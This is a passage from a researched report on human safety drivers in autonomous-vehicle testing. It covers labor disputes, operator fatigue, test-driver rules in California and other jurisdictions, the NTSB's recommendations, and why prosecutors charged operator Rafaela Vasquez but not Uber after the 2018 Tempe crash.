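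The Teamsters (2025) backed a Massachusetts bill that would require human operators in all autonomous vehicles and opposed one sponsored by Waymo. In Boston, the union supported an ordinance that would commission a study of the vehicles' effects and base the city's rules on it, according to Gizmodo. Axios' *Why unions are becoming a problem for self-driving cars* (2025) reported Waymo's statement that the ordinance would effectively ban its cars. Ride-hailing drivers in Seattle protested against Waymo's plans in October 2025, according to their union's announcement in The Stand, *Robotaxis, a ‘needless and dangerous corporate experiment’* (2025). In August 2026, OECD's *Teamsters Sue California Over Autonomous Truck Regulations Citing Safety and Job Risks* (2026) recorded the union's lawsuit against California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which claims that the department failed to properly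 assess the risks of driverless heavy trucks.

The industry replies that driverless cars are safer and create other work, but the unions are right that the new jobs will not replace all the old ones. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, has said that robotaxis aren't eliminating human jobs, because people still have to change tires and calibrate sensors. Fortune (2026) puts the need at about 190 workers to build and service every 1,000 vehicles deployed in a year. If each vehicle replaced just one full-time driver, the new jobs would replace fewer than a fifth of those lost. A George Washington University study cited in The Daily Upside's *The Gig's Up* estimates that robotaxis could cut frontline jobs by 57 to 76 percent.

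The Teamsters' safety argument is weaker. When a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school, Teamsters California demanded that the state suspend the company's license. Waymo replied that, according to its model, a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph, ArcaMax reported. A mandatory operator would probably be less attentive, since the job would be supervising a car that seldom fails.

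Peter Finn of Teamsters California made a better case for human operators when he spoke to ArcaMax. He asked what would happen if Waymo cars blocked streets during an earthquake, as they had in San Francisco after a power outage in December. An operator could drive a stalled car out of the way, which doesn't depend on noticing a rare error in time.

That protection would be expensive. The Daily Upside reports that Waymo has about 4,000 robotaxis and provides 500,000 rides a week. At $27 an hour, and assuming each car carried an operator for 16 hours a day, wages alone would add about $24 to the cost of each ride. Developers could try to address the problem more cheaply with better remote assistance or more staff on the streets.

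### Do poor conditions make testing less safe?

Fatigue is the best-documented risk, and it also affects drivers with secure jobs. Ahlström and colleagues followed the Swedish operators for two months and found that 27 percent of their shifts came after less than six hours of sleep. The operators rated themselves as sleepy in only 1 percent of shifts. However, two of the eight said that at least once a month they became so sleepy while driving for work, in a shuttle, bus or tram, that they struggled to continue or had to stop. The operators could take short breaks whenever they needed them. Contract drivers who are afraid to ask for a break might do worse, and Tesla's factory workers might come to their extra hours already tired, but both of these are inferences.

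There is also evidence that drivers keep quiet about problems. One driver in China was afraid of seeming incompetent by asking a manager simple questions, and another kept theories about the car's faults private until they were certain. Both worried about their lack of technical knowledge, and neither blamed the type of contract. Two former Adecco drivers spoke to Bloomberg anonymously because they feared for their job prospects. In an unverified review on Glassdoor's *Truck driver* (2025), someone who says they worked on Waymo's trucks through Transdev alleges a hostile workplace and says they could speak freely only after a confidentiality agreement expired.

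An agency driver hoping for a staff job has a reason not to annoy the company by reporting faults, and a company that punishes accidents gives drivers a reason to hide near misses. These incentives don't prove that contract drivers report fewer faults. The car also records every takeover, so safety drivers can hide less than most workers.

Contracting can also leave it unclear who supervises the driver. Former Waymo drivers said the Adecco managers formally responsible for their performance reviews were rarely around. Adecco said its teams were dedicated to answering drivers' concerns. Thin supervision may have allowed drivers to eat meals at the wheel, but that is again an inference. Direct employment does not guarantee better supervision, since Uber employed Vasquez and apparently never watched her recordings. ComfortDelGro (2026), which runs buses and taxis in Singapore, says it briefs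 its safety operators every day, sends supervisors out with them and reviews video from the cabin. A developer that hires a contractor can write the same checks into the contract and ask to see the results.

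## What does the law require of a safety driver during a test?

A safety driver generally has to obey the same traffic laws as someone steering by hand, watch the road for the whole test, and take over immediately when needed. If the car breaks a traffic law while driving itself, police in most places can hold the safety driver responsible. Requirements for companies vary more between governments. In 2018, Arizona let Uber test without an application, while California now issues a permit for each driver. Neither state has specifically required companies to check that their drivers are watching the road.

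Traffic law applies to the person in the driver's seat, who can be ticketed or criminally charged for breaking it. Testing permits bind the company, and violating them puts its permission to test at risk. Some laws also define who counts as the driver or operator while the automated driving system is on, which can determine whether traffic law applies to the safety driver.

In the United States, most rules for safety drivers are state law. The federal regulator, NHTSA, sets safety standards for vehicles, while the states regulate how people operate them, as the NTSB explains. NHTSA published three policy documents on automated vehicles between 2016 and 2018. The last one suggested that states consider requirements for test drivers but gave no examples.

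### Arizona's rules at the time of the Tempe crash

When Uber began testing in Arizona, an August 2015 executive order governed automated vehicles. It let companies test with or without a person in the vehicle, as long as someone inside or outside could direct its movement if necessary. It did not tell the state transportation department to ask companies for applications.

The governor issued another order on March 1, 2018, 17 days before the crash. It required a company testing with nobody in the vehicle to state in writing, within 60 days of starting, that the vehicle met federal standards or had an exemption, could bring itself to a safe stop after a failure, and met registration, licensing and insurance requirements. The department had no process for checking these statements. A company with a person in the vehicle only had to follow existing law, so Uber submitted nothing.

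Arizona therefore required Vasquez to have only an ordinary driver's license. Uber's Volvos were too light to require a commercial one, and state law did not class the company as a taxi service. Uber's hiring limits, training course and phone ban were company policy, so a driver who broke them could be fired but would not necessarily face a penalty from the state.

Two traffic laws covered the safety driver's conduct more directly. One required drivers to "exercise due care to avoid colliding with any pedestrian on any roadway". That duty applied even though Herzberg was crossing where the law required her to yield to cars. The other banned watching broadcast television or video on a display "while a person is driving a motor vehicle".

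A court would probably have counted Vasquez as the driver even while the ADS was steering. Arizona's traffic code defines a driver as someone who drives a vehicle or is in actual physical control of it, and she sat at working controls that would have switched off the ADS if she had used them. No court had to decide this, because prosecutors charged her with crimes that a person can commit without driving. The video ban would also not have applied if, as her lawyers said, she was only listening to the show. The duty of due care would have applied either way.

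In 2021, Arizona's legislature wrote the governor's approach into law. The statute allows testing with a licensed human driver who can take over, and treats an engaged automated driving system as the driver or operator when deciding whether a vehicle has complied with traffic law. A safety driver could now argue that someone else should get the ticket for the car's mistake. That argument would help much less against a charge like endangerment, which depends on what a person knew and did.

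Arizona had not issued Uber a testing permit, so it had none to revoke after the crash. Eight days later, the governor directed the transportation department to suspend Uber's testing. The NTSB listed the department's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor in the crash.

### Who may be a test driver in California

In December 2016, Uber started testing in San Francisco without a permit, arguing that its cars weren't autonomous because a person had to supervise them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber then sent test cars to Arizona.

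California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text approved in April 2026, states that having a person monitor a vehicle does not change whether it counts as an autonomous test vehicle. The current rules also cover any vehicle designed with the goal of driving at Level 3, 4 or 5, regardless of how well it drives now.

California first set qualifications for test drivers in 2014, according to Justia's *California Code of Regulations*. The 2026 revision extended testing to heavy trucks, and the DMV described it as the most comprehensive set of such rules in the country in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A test driver, whether an employee or a contractor, must have:

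- a license of the right class for the vehicle, and a valid license for the previous three years
- no more than one point on their record for the violations the rule lists
- no at-fault crash that injured or killed anyone
- no conviction or license suspension for drunk or drugged driving in the previous ten years
- completed the company's training program

The company gives the DMV each driver's name and license number, and the DMV issues a permit that must be in the car during tests. The company must also enroll its drivers in a state program that notifies employers when a driver's record changes. If a driver stops meeting the requirements, the company must remove them immediately.

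These rules would have excluded some people Uber accepted, since Uber required only one year of driving experience from some applicants. But they probably wouldn't have excluded Vasquez. The list of violations leaves out the general category in California's points law that covers ordinary speeding, so her two recent speeding citations would not have counted, and her citation for driving on a suspended license was too old to count.

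A two-year permit costs $3,600 for up to 10 vehicles and 20 drivers, plus $50 for each additional set of that size. Uber's Tempe operation, with 40 cars and 254 operators, would have paid about $4,200. An applicant must also show that it can pay $5 million in damages, and must test its vehicles under controlled conditions before putting them on public roads.

### The duty to watch and take over

California defines a test driver as a person in the driver's seat who is expected to monitor the surroundings, supervise the car and the ADS, and be able to take control at any time. The DMV expanded this definition during the 2026 revision. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the driver has to simultaneously follow what is happening around the vehicle, how its steering and brakes are responding, and how the ADS is handling the situation.

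The test driver must also know the limits of the technology and be able to drive safely in any conditions that might reasonably arise during the test. They must obey all traffic laws "whether the vehicle is in autonomous mode or conventional mode", unless they need to break one for someone's safety. For example, a driver may cross a solid line to avoid hitting a cyclist.

One oddly weak sentence in the rules requires the driver either to have situational awareness or to be actively monitoring the vehicle and able to take over. Read literally, it would not require a driver who knows what is going on to monitor the vehicle. The definition of a test driver largely closes this gap, because monitoring is part of the role it defines.

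California's testing rules use "driver" only for someone controlling the car by hand. But the 2012 state law they are based on defines the "operator" as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who causes the technology to engage. A safety driver is therefore the car's operator even while the automated driving system is driving.

These duties appear in rules addressed to the company, which may not test unless its driver meets them. If a driver ignores the road, the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit. The DMV normally has to give 15 days' notice of a suspension or revocation, but must act immediately if the testing poses an imminent hazard. It can act on the conduct of a company's contractors as well as its employees, so hiring drivers through a contractor, as Waymo does, doesn't protect the permit. Traffic and criminal law determine whether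 the driver personally committed an offense.

### What California leaves to the company

The training program must include behind-the-wheel lessons in which an experienced driver teaches trainees what the ADS can and can't do. Trainees must also practice recovering from dangerous situations. The instruction must match the trainee's experience with the technology to the system's maturity.

The matching requirement doesn't specify whether more advanced cars need more or less experienced drivers, so a company could read it as permission to put less experienced drivers in its most advanced cars. That would be a mistake if Koopman and Osyk are right about supervision. The rule also sets no minimum number of training hours, although the company has to send the DMV a course outline and report major changes within ten business days.

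The test-driver rules do not require a camera facing the driver, a second operator or a review of recordings, so Uber's failure to watch its recordings would not clearly have broken them. They limit working hours only for drivers of heavy trucks, who must follow the same rules as other truckers and join a drug and alcohol testing program. A company may therefore keep a safety driver in a robotaxi for ten hours if ordinary labor law allows it.

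The 2026 revision gives DMV reviewers an opportunity to ask about driver inattention. An applicant must now describe its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its vehicles do not pose an unreasonable risk. It must explain how it finds and manages safety risks, and give examples of incidents it has detected and how it responded. Reviewers may consult outside experts. The list of subjects the company must address does not include driver inattention, but a good reviewer would ask how often drivers look away.

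### Reporting crashes and failures

Crash reporting is the main federal duty connected with testing, and it falls on companies, not safety drivers. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which an ADS was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The order would therefore cover a crash like the one in Tempe, where the driver's steering switched off the ADS just before impact.

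California requires the same reports and will continue to do so even if NHTSA withdraws its order. Companies must also store at least the 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision and keep it for three years. That data would show what the car detected, but the rule doesn't mention cabin video, so evidence of what the driver was doing still depends on whether the company chose to install a camera.

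The 2026 rules ended California's yearly disengagement reports, the source of most public data on safety drivers. The California DMV concluded that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It agreed with the industry, which had argued that counting routine switch-offs of the self-driving system was burdensome and revealed little about safety. The DMV describes the old rules as requiring reports of every switch-off, but those rules were narrower.

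Companies must now file monthly reports of each time a test driver took over because of a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". This is a malfunction in the automated driving system (ADS) or another vehicle system that keeps the ADS from reliably doing its part of the driving. For each takeover, the company must give the time, the location to within about 11 meters, and the cause in plain language. The duty began 120 days after the rules took effect, which would be late August 2026 if the 120 days ran from the rules' approval.

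Companies can't leave a failure out of their reports just because their simulations show that nothing would have happened. That matters because nearly all switch-offs of the self-driving system looked harmless in Waymo's simulations. The change also replaces a yearly report with a monthly one, and a standard template should make the reports easier to compare.

But the new count may omit some of the takeovers that reveal most about safety drivers. Suppose a driver brakes because the car doesn't seem to have detected a pedestrian. If the software was about to slow down anyway, the takeover was precautionary and the company doesn't have to report it. If the software had misclassified the pedestrian, the company has to decide whether that was a "malfunction" even though every component was working. The DMV's definition includes degraded performance, which supports reporting it, but a company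 could reasonably disagree. The reports also have no field for who noticed the problem or how quickly the driver reacted.

Another new monthly report covers hard braking by the ADS on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. It includes any event in which the car brakes harder than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 meters per second, or about 7 mph. The company must state what object the software was braking for, or that there was "no recognized object". These reports should show the false alarms that Uber worried about when it made its system pause before emergency braking, but they will not show cases where a car should have braked and didn't.

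### Who gets the ticket?

Police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless car after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They issued no citation because the car had no human driver, according to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*. If a safety driver had been in the seat, the officers could have cited the driver, even though the software made the turn.

Since July 1, 2026, police in California have been able to send the company a notice of noncompliance when a car breaks a traffic law in autonomous mode. The officer must confirm that the automated driving system was on. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review because the car's behavior was dangerous.

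Although lawmakers were responding mainly to driverless cars, the definition of the notice covers any autonomous vehicle operating in autonomous mode. An officer who stops a test car can therefore apparently cite the safety driver, notify the company, or do both. A driver can get a fine and points on their license, but the law sets no specific penalty for a company that collects repeated notices, according to Fox LA's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*. The DMV decides how the notices affect the company's permit.

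If the authorities find a test driver at fault in a crash that injures someone, the driver may no longer qualify for the job, and the company would then have to remove them. The rules make no exception for a crash that began with the car's mistake. Whether this is fair depends on whether an attentive driver could have prevented the crash, which the driver's record won't show.

### Stricter states and other countries

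New York's 2017 testing law went further than California's rules by requiring direct state police supervision of tests, at the company's expense. It also required a licensed person in the driver's seat. Police supervision may discourage reckless testing, but an officer escorting a car can't see whether the driver is paying attention. Pennsylvania's 2018 guidance addressed inattention more directly by asking for a second trained person in the car above 25 mph.

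Britain does not require a testing permit for an ordinary trial with a safety driver. Under the government's code of practice, first published in 2015, a trial can go ahead if the vehicle is roadworthy and insured and a driver or operator, inside or outside the vehicle, is ready and able to take over. The code isn't law, but it says that failing to follow it may be relevant to liability in court. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the seat from prosecution for the car's driving only if the government has authorized the vehicle as self-driving, so it does not protect the safety driver of a prototype.

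Germany's Road Traffic Act has required a testing permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority since 2021. If the system still needs a driver, a reliable driver who is familiar with the technology must monitor the vehicle at all times. A physically present technical supervisor can do this for systems designed to work without a driver. German law also treats the person who switches on an automated driving function as the driver, even if they aren't steering. The vehicle's registered keeper, normally the company in a test, is liable for injuries and damage without proof of fault, so an injured pedestrian seeking compensation doesn't have to show that the safety driver was careless.

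China's national road-test rules, in force since September 2021, resemble California's. A test driver needs a contract with the company, more than three years' driving experience, training, and a record free of drunk driving and of crashes in which they were responsible for a death or serious injury. The driver must monitor the vehicle and its surroundings throughout the test and take over when necessary. If the car breaks a traffic law, the police deal with the driver under ordinary traffic law, which the drivers interviewed by Chu and colleagues had complained about. Under Shenzhen's 2022 regulations, the police likewise deal with the driver if the car has one, and otherwise with the vehicle's owner or manager.

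| Jurisdiction | Person required | Qualifications | Duties | Who answers for a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2026 | Test driver in the driver's seat, unless the company has a driverless permit | Three years with a valid license, limits on violations and crashes, company training, individual permit | Monitor, take over immediately, obey traffic law in both modes | Test driver; police can also notify the company |
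| Arizona, March 2018 | None | Ordinary license for a person at the wheel | Due care toward pedestrians; no watching video while driving | Probably the person at the wheel, but no court decided |
| New York, 2017 law | Licensed person in the driver's seat, with police supervision | Valid license | Be ready to take control | Ordinary traffic law applies, so usually the person in the seat |
| United Kingdom | Driver or operator, inside or outside the vehicle | Suitable license; training under the code | Stay ready and able to take over, obey traffic law | Driver or operator |
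| Germany, since 2021 | Driver, or a technical supervisor on site | Reliable and familiar with the technology | Monitor permanently | Driver, if there is one; the keeper pays for damage regardless of fault |
| China, 2021 rules | Test driver | More than three years' driving, clean record, contract, training | Monitor constantly, take over when necessary | Test driver |

If the safety driver is responsible, the police know whom to stop and the driver has a personal reason to watch the road. But fear of a fine can't prevent the vigilance decrement. The company is best able to reduce the risk because it chooses the shift length, crew size and cameras, and a rule that penalizes only the driver puts no pressure on it. Germany's rule on damages is the clearest exception in the table.

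### What became of the NTSB's recommendations

In December 2019, the NTSB (2019) sent the recommendations from its Tempe investigation to NHTSA, the governor of Arizona, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators and Uber. It asked for replies within 90 days but cannot make anyone follow the recommendations.

The National Transportation Safety Board asked NHTSA to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing automated vehicles on public roads. It also asked NHTSA to evaluate these reports continually and decide whether each company had adequate safeguards, including "adequate monitoring of vehicle operator engagement". Under this process, a federal regulator would have reviewed how Uber oversaw its drivers.

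NHTSA does not appear to have adopted either recommendation. The crash reports it has required since 2021 are useful, but they arrive only after a crash. In September 2026, the US Department of Transportation published a national strategy for automated vehicles that creates no binding obligations, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). In it, the department promises an advance notice of a possible rule on how well an ADS must perform, an early step in federal rulemaking. Such a rule would cover the software and might not mention the person supervising it.

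The NTSB asked Arizona to require developers to apply for a testing permit with a plan to manage the risks of crashes and inattentive operators, and to have a group of experts evaluate the application before approving it. Arizona's 2021 statute did not adopt this system. The state had set up the Institute of Automated Mobility in October 2018 to conduct research and help develop policy, not to approve tests.

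The NTSB recommended that the motor vehicle administrators' association tell other states about the crash and encourage them to adopt the same application and expert review, but the association can only advise its members. California's 2026 rules come close to what the NTSB wanted, with a required application, a description of the safety case and optional outside experts. They still don't explicitly require the plan for operator inattention, the part most relevant to the Tempe crash.

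The NTSB recommended that Uber finish setting up a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks. Uber had told investigators in May 2019 that this would take four to five years, but it sold its self-driving division to Aurora in January 2021. California now expects companies to describe a system with the four parts that the NTSB specified for Uber: safety policy, risk management, assurance and promotion.

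## Why was the operator prosecuted and not Uber?

Sheila Polk, the county attorney who reviewed possible charges against Uber, decided in March 2019 that the company was not criminally liable for the Tempe crash. She gave no reasons. Arizona law probably made the decision easier, because it imposed almost no specific duties on a company testing with a person at the wheel. To convict Uber, prosecutors would have had to prove a crime by its senior managers, while the main evidence against Vasquez was a video of her looking away from the road. The facts investigators later published could have supported a case against Uber, but it would have been hard to win.

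### A decision without reasons

Polk's county, Yavapai, handled the case only because prosecutors in Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had previously worked with Uber. According to Jones Day's *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash*, the prosecutors and Uber had taken part in a public safety campaign.

Polk (2019) wrote in a one-page letter that her office had found, after a thorough review, "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". That removed Maricopa's conflict of interest, so she sent the case back with only Vasquez's liability left to decide. She thought the crash video probably did not show events accurately, and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen".

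The Maricopa prosecutors who had stepped aside because of their ties to Uber later prosecuted Uber's employee. This looks bad but doesn't show bias, since Polk made the decision about Uber. The timing mattered more, because Polk decided eight months before the NTSB published its findings on Uber, and the grand jury indicted Vasquez nine months after that. No prosecutor publicly compared the cases against the company and the operator with all the evidence available. A Maricopa prosecutor who wanted to reconsider Uber after reading the NTSB report would have faced the same conflict of interest.

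In *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*, Wamsley quotes Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, as writing that the letter "doesn't exonerate Uber". The government could still have pursued Uber's managers or employees, according to Wamsley, but prosecutors charged only Vasquez.

### When a company commits a crime in Arizona

Arizona can convict a company on any of three grounds, which appear in the Arizona Legislature's *Criminal liability of enterprises; definitions* and in a bill summary by the Arizona House of Representatives:

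- The offense consists of failing to carry out a specific duty that the law imposes.
- The company's directors, or a "high managerial agent" acting within their job, committed, authorized, ordered or recklessly tolerated the conduct on its behalf.
- Any employee or other agent committed the offense on the job and on the company's behalf, and the offense is either minor (a misdemeanor or petty offense) or one whose statute makes companies liable.

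Uber had few specific legal duties to break. Arizona didn't require it to apply for permission, monitor its safety drivers or put two people in each car. Turning off Volvo's emergency braking apparently broke no equipment rule either. NHTSA had set no standard for automatic emergency braking, and Uber told the NTSB that every system required by federal standards kept working while the ADS drove.

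Uber's liability for an offense by an ordinary employee like Vasquez was only a narrow possibility. Negligent homicide is a felony, so her employment alone didn't make Uber liable for it. Endangerment is a misdemeanor when the risk is of injury and not imminent death, so Uber might have faced a misdemeanor charge even if its managers had done nothing wrong. Uber would have replied that an employee who breaks the phone ban to watch a show isn't acting on its behalf. The charge would also have been an odd fit for a fatal crash, and Counsel Stack's *Fines against enterprises* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $20,000 for the most serious class of misdemeanor, compared with $1 million for a felony.

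That leaves senior management, or "high managerial agents", a label that covers officers and people with comparable authority over company policy. Arizona courts have read it fairly broadly. In 2010, the state's Court of Appeals upheld the convictions of Far West Water & Sewer, a utility prosecuted after two workers died in an underground sewage tank. The offenses included negligent homicide and endangerment, which also figured in Vasquez's case. According to PastPaperHero's *State v. Far W. Water & Sewer, Inc*, a summary for law students, the court held that both the president and a supervisor could count as high managerial agents because they had discretion over important operational and safety matters.

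### Could the known facts have met the test?

Prosecutors would have had to show that a sufficiently senior person at Uber was criminally negligent and that the negligence caused Herzberg's death. Proving this would probably have been harder than finding such a person, since Uber called the switch to lone operators an operational decision and its head of operations also had the duties of a safety manager.

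There is some evidence that people inside Uber saw the danger. Drawing on a 2022 Wired article by Lauren Smiley, Marc Green reports in *Death By Uber 1* that some staff worried about boredom among lone operators and proposed random checks of the cabin video. A few days before the crash, at least one supervisor asked Uber to bring back the second person because cars with lone operators often returned damaged. A prosecutor would have wanted to know who received that warning and what they did about it. However, the account is second-hand, and no court has tested it.

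Uber's record before the Tempe crash suggests that the danger to pedestrians was not obvious from past harm, and the company could have used that record in its defense. Between September 2016 and the crash, Uber logged 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, Uber's cars hit a bent post and a parked car in two, and the other two were vandalism. The fleet had also driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. But operators often encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained them to expect it. Its software could not predict that a pedestrian would do so.

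Negligence also requires that the risk was unjustifiable. Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and agreed with Volvo on which command would take priority. Both systems were running together when testing resumed nine months later, which makes it harder to argue that Uber had to test without the extra protection.

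Causation might have been easier to prove than negligence. In 17 of Volvo's 20 simulations, the car avoided the pedestrian, and in the other three it hit the pedestrian at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, repeated the crash on a closed course with a real car and a dummy. With its standard braking, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed greatly before hitting it. In Uber's own simulation, its September 2018 software braked more than four seconds before the impact would have occurred and prevented it.

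These tests show that better protection was possible, but not that a manager's failure to provide it was a gross deviation from reasonable care. In 2018 there was little detailed guidance on safety drivers to compare Uber against. The best comparison was the two-person crew, which Jalopnik found to be normal elsewhere in the industry, but Waymo also used lone drivers. "No basis" was too strong if it meant that no legal theory could apply to Uber, but a prosecutor could reasonably have doubted that a jury would convict.

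Individual managers could also have faced charges. Under the statute reproduced in Justia's *Criminal liability of an individual for conduct of an enterprise* (2023), a person who commits an offense on a company's behalf is as liable as if they had acted for themselves. But several people shaped the software, the crew size and the supervision, and prosecutors would have had to prove that one of them was personally negligent enough for a conviction. In Vasquez's case, prosecutors could point to the operator's own conduct on one drive.

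### The family's settlement

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family on undisclosed terms less than two weeks after the crash. It also closed its Arizona testing program (Fortune, 2019). Green's claim that the state let Uber escape any liability is true only of criminal liability.

A civil claim would have been much easier to win than a criminal case. The family would have needed to show only that negligence was more likely than not, and employers generally have to pay for harm that employees cause through negligence at work. Uber could have owed damages even if a jury had blamed only Vasquez. The settlement avoided a public trial over how Uber ran its tests, but it did not prevent a prosecution, because a family cannot settle a criminal case on the state's behalf.

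According to ABC15's *Yavapai County Attorney clears Uber in deadly self-driving car crash in Tempe*, the family also blamed Tempe and filed a $10 million claim against the city, arguing that a brick path across the median invited people to cross there. Four signs on the median prohibited crossing. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks and made the signs double-sided.

### What the NTSB meant by "probable cause"

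The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and traced all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The vote was 3–0, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car*. Board chairman Robert Sumwalt called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber.

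The NTSB uses "probable cause" to mean the main explanation of a crash, whereas in American criminal law it means enough evidence to justify an arrest or a charge. Under the agency's regulations, its investigators do not determine anyone's rights or liabilities, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. The agency investigates to prevent future crashes, and none of its six recommendations was about Vasquez.

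Green, an expert witness on human error, argues that the "probable cause" label assigns blame anyway. *Death By Uber 4* traces the label to an aviation tradition of treating the last event before a crash as the probable cause and earlier events as only contributing. Green notes that the NTSB did not apply this consistently, since Herzberg's crossing and the software's failure also came just before the impact. This is a good objection. The NTSB criticized the software in detail, but it left the failure to recognize Herzberg out of its one-paragraph statement of causes, which is what most people read.

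He also cites Holden's 2009 review of 27 NTSB investigations, in 26 of which the NTSB identified a human as the cause. That suggests a pattern but doesn't show that the findings were wrong, because a person can be last in a chain of events and still be badly at fault.

### The moral crumple zone

Anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern of blame in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system. She developed the idea from cases such as the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447, in which operators took blame for failures of systems they only partly controlled.

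Parts of the Tempe case fit her description closely. Uber's software held back braking in an emergency and left the operator to act. Vasquez had no say in that design or in the decisions to disable Volvo's automatic emergency braking and make her work alone, but she was the only one prosecuted.

The moral crumple zone fits this case less well in two respects. Elish's concept applies to people with limited control over the system, but Vasquez could have stopped the car at any time by braking. The operators at Three Mile Island were trying to understand confusing instruments, whereas Vasquez was not watching the road. Uber also faced consequences, since it paid the family, left Arizona and received severe public criticism from the NTSB. The concept describes where the criminal blame went, but whether Vasquez deserved it depends on what she could reasonably have done.

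### Green's defense of the operator

Green judges responsibility by who had the most time and knowledge to prevent the crash. Uber had months and large resources, while Vasquez had a few seconds. This is persuasive as an argument about prevention, because one decision by Uber could have protected everyone its cars met. It is less persuasive as a defense, because Vasquez could have put the phone away before she left the garage. By the same standard, Green says Herzberg was probably the major cause, but Arizona drivers must take due care even around pedestrians who break the rules.

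He also argues that the car failed to alert Vasquez in time, and he considers timely alerts a basic property of Level 3 automation. In *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a post in a student-run law journal, Houck similarly asks whether anyone can be expected to respond instantly, and quotes Ford's driverless vehicle expert, Jim McBride, who said that asking drivers to intervene instantaneously was "not a fair proposition". These criticisms are about cars whose drivers may look away until an alert sounds, but Uber told its safety drivers to watch the road constantly because the prototype might not detect its own mistakes.

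Green's boldest claim is that looking away had no effect on the outcome. He argues that very few people supervising a reliable self-driving car would have avoided Herzberg even with their eyes on the road, because it was dark, she came from the side, and long supervision slows reactions. His *Death By Uber Part 2* disputes the police reconstruction the charge relied on. Some of his criticism is fair, since the police calculation left an average driver very little margin.

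The evidence doesn't support the claim that almost everyone would have failed. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. On Victor's test track, where drivers had about three seconds to act, 55 of 76 (72 percent) avoided an obstacle that the car ignored. That track was easier than Mill Avenue at night, so the share in Tempe might have been lower. By the NTSB's figures, even a driver who took three seconds after the curve to brake hard would have hit Herzberg at about 24 mph instead of 39, and pedestrians are much more likely to survive at that speed.

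A weaker version of Green's argument would have helped Vasquez at trial. To convict her of negligent homicide, prosecutors would have had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that Herzberg would have lived if Vasquez had paid attention. If even one in four attentive operators would still have killed Herzberg, a jury might well have had that doubt. The argument is much weaker against an endangerment charge, which doesn't require a death.

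### The case against the operator

The case for holding Vasquez responsible starts with the phone ban. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that she knew the rule. According to the NTSB, she streamed a show on her phone throughout the drive. Her lawyers said she was reading work messages, which would make her much less culpable.

Her inattention also went beyond ordinary mind-wandering, since she was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. Her job was to catch mistakes like the one the car made, and nobody else could have done so that night.

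Landsberg faulted Uber as well as the operator. He wrote that the crash was "predictable and avoidable", and criticized Uber for installing cameras but not checking whether operators obeyed the phone rules. He also attributed her behavior to 73 uneventful trips, ending with the words "Automation complacency!" Green quotes this passage as the NTSB report's explanation, but it comes from Landsberg's statement.

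### Does complacency excuse or only explain?

The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and Green thinks this should have cleared her. He argues that nobody could stay attentive through 73 circuits of the same road, so looking away was a normal human response to the task Uber gave her. In his view, blaming complacency places the cause in her mind instead of in Uber's test program. He also calls the explanation circular, because investigators infer complacency from the crash and then use it to explain the crash.

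Calling Vasquez complacent is not circular, because video shows her looking away long before the crash and would have shown the same behavior if Herzberg had never crossed the road. Experiments have also measured complacency in drivers who did not crash. But Green is right that the term explains little unless one also asks what caused the complacency, and Uber's test program was a large part of the cause.

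Complacency excuses a lapse only to the extent that the person couldn't control it. An operator who watches the road for an hour and then fails to notice a pedestrian has a good excuse, because vigilance declines even in people who are trying. An operator who sets up a show before the drive has a much weaker one, because they made that choice before that night's drive could bore them. The law treats sleepy drivers in much the same way, since they can't choose when they fall asleep but can choose not to drive when they know they are drowsy.

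Green could answer that complacency also influenced the earlier choice, because Vasquez had come to see using a phone as harmless after dozens of safe trips. That makes her decision easier to understand and might justify a lighter sentence, but it doesn't make the decision reasonable, because Uber had trained her to expect the car to fail and told her not to use a phone. If her lawyers were right that Uber expected her to read messages while driving, however, she would have a much better excuse than complacency, namely that she was following instructions.

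Complacency counts against Uber whichever account is true. If people predictably stop watching, a company that relies on one person to watch has to plan for it. Blaming Uber more doesn't require blaming Vasquez less, so showing that Uber deserved more blame doesn't show that she deserved none. The criminal case is open to criticism mainly because prosecutors brought only Vasquez to court.

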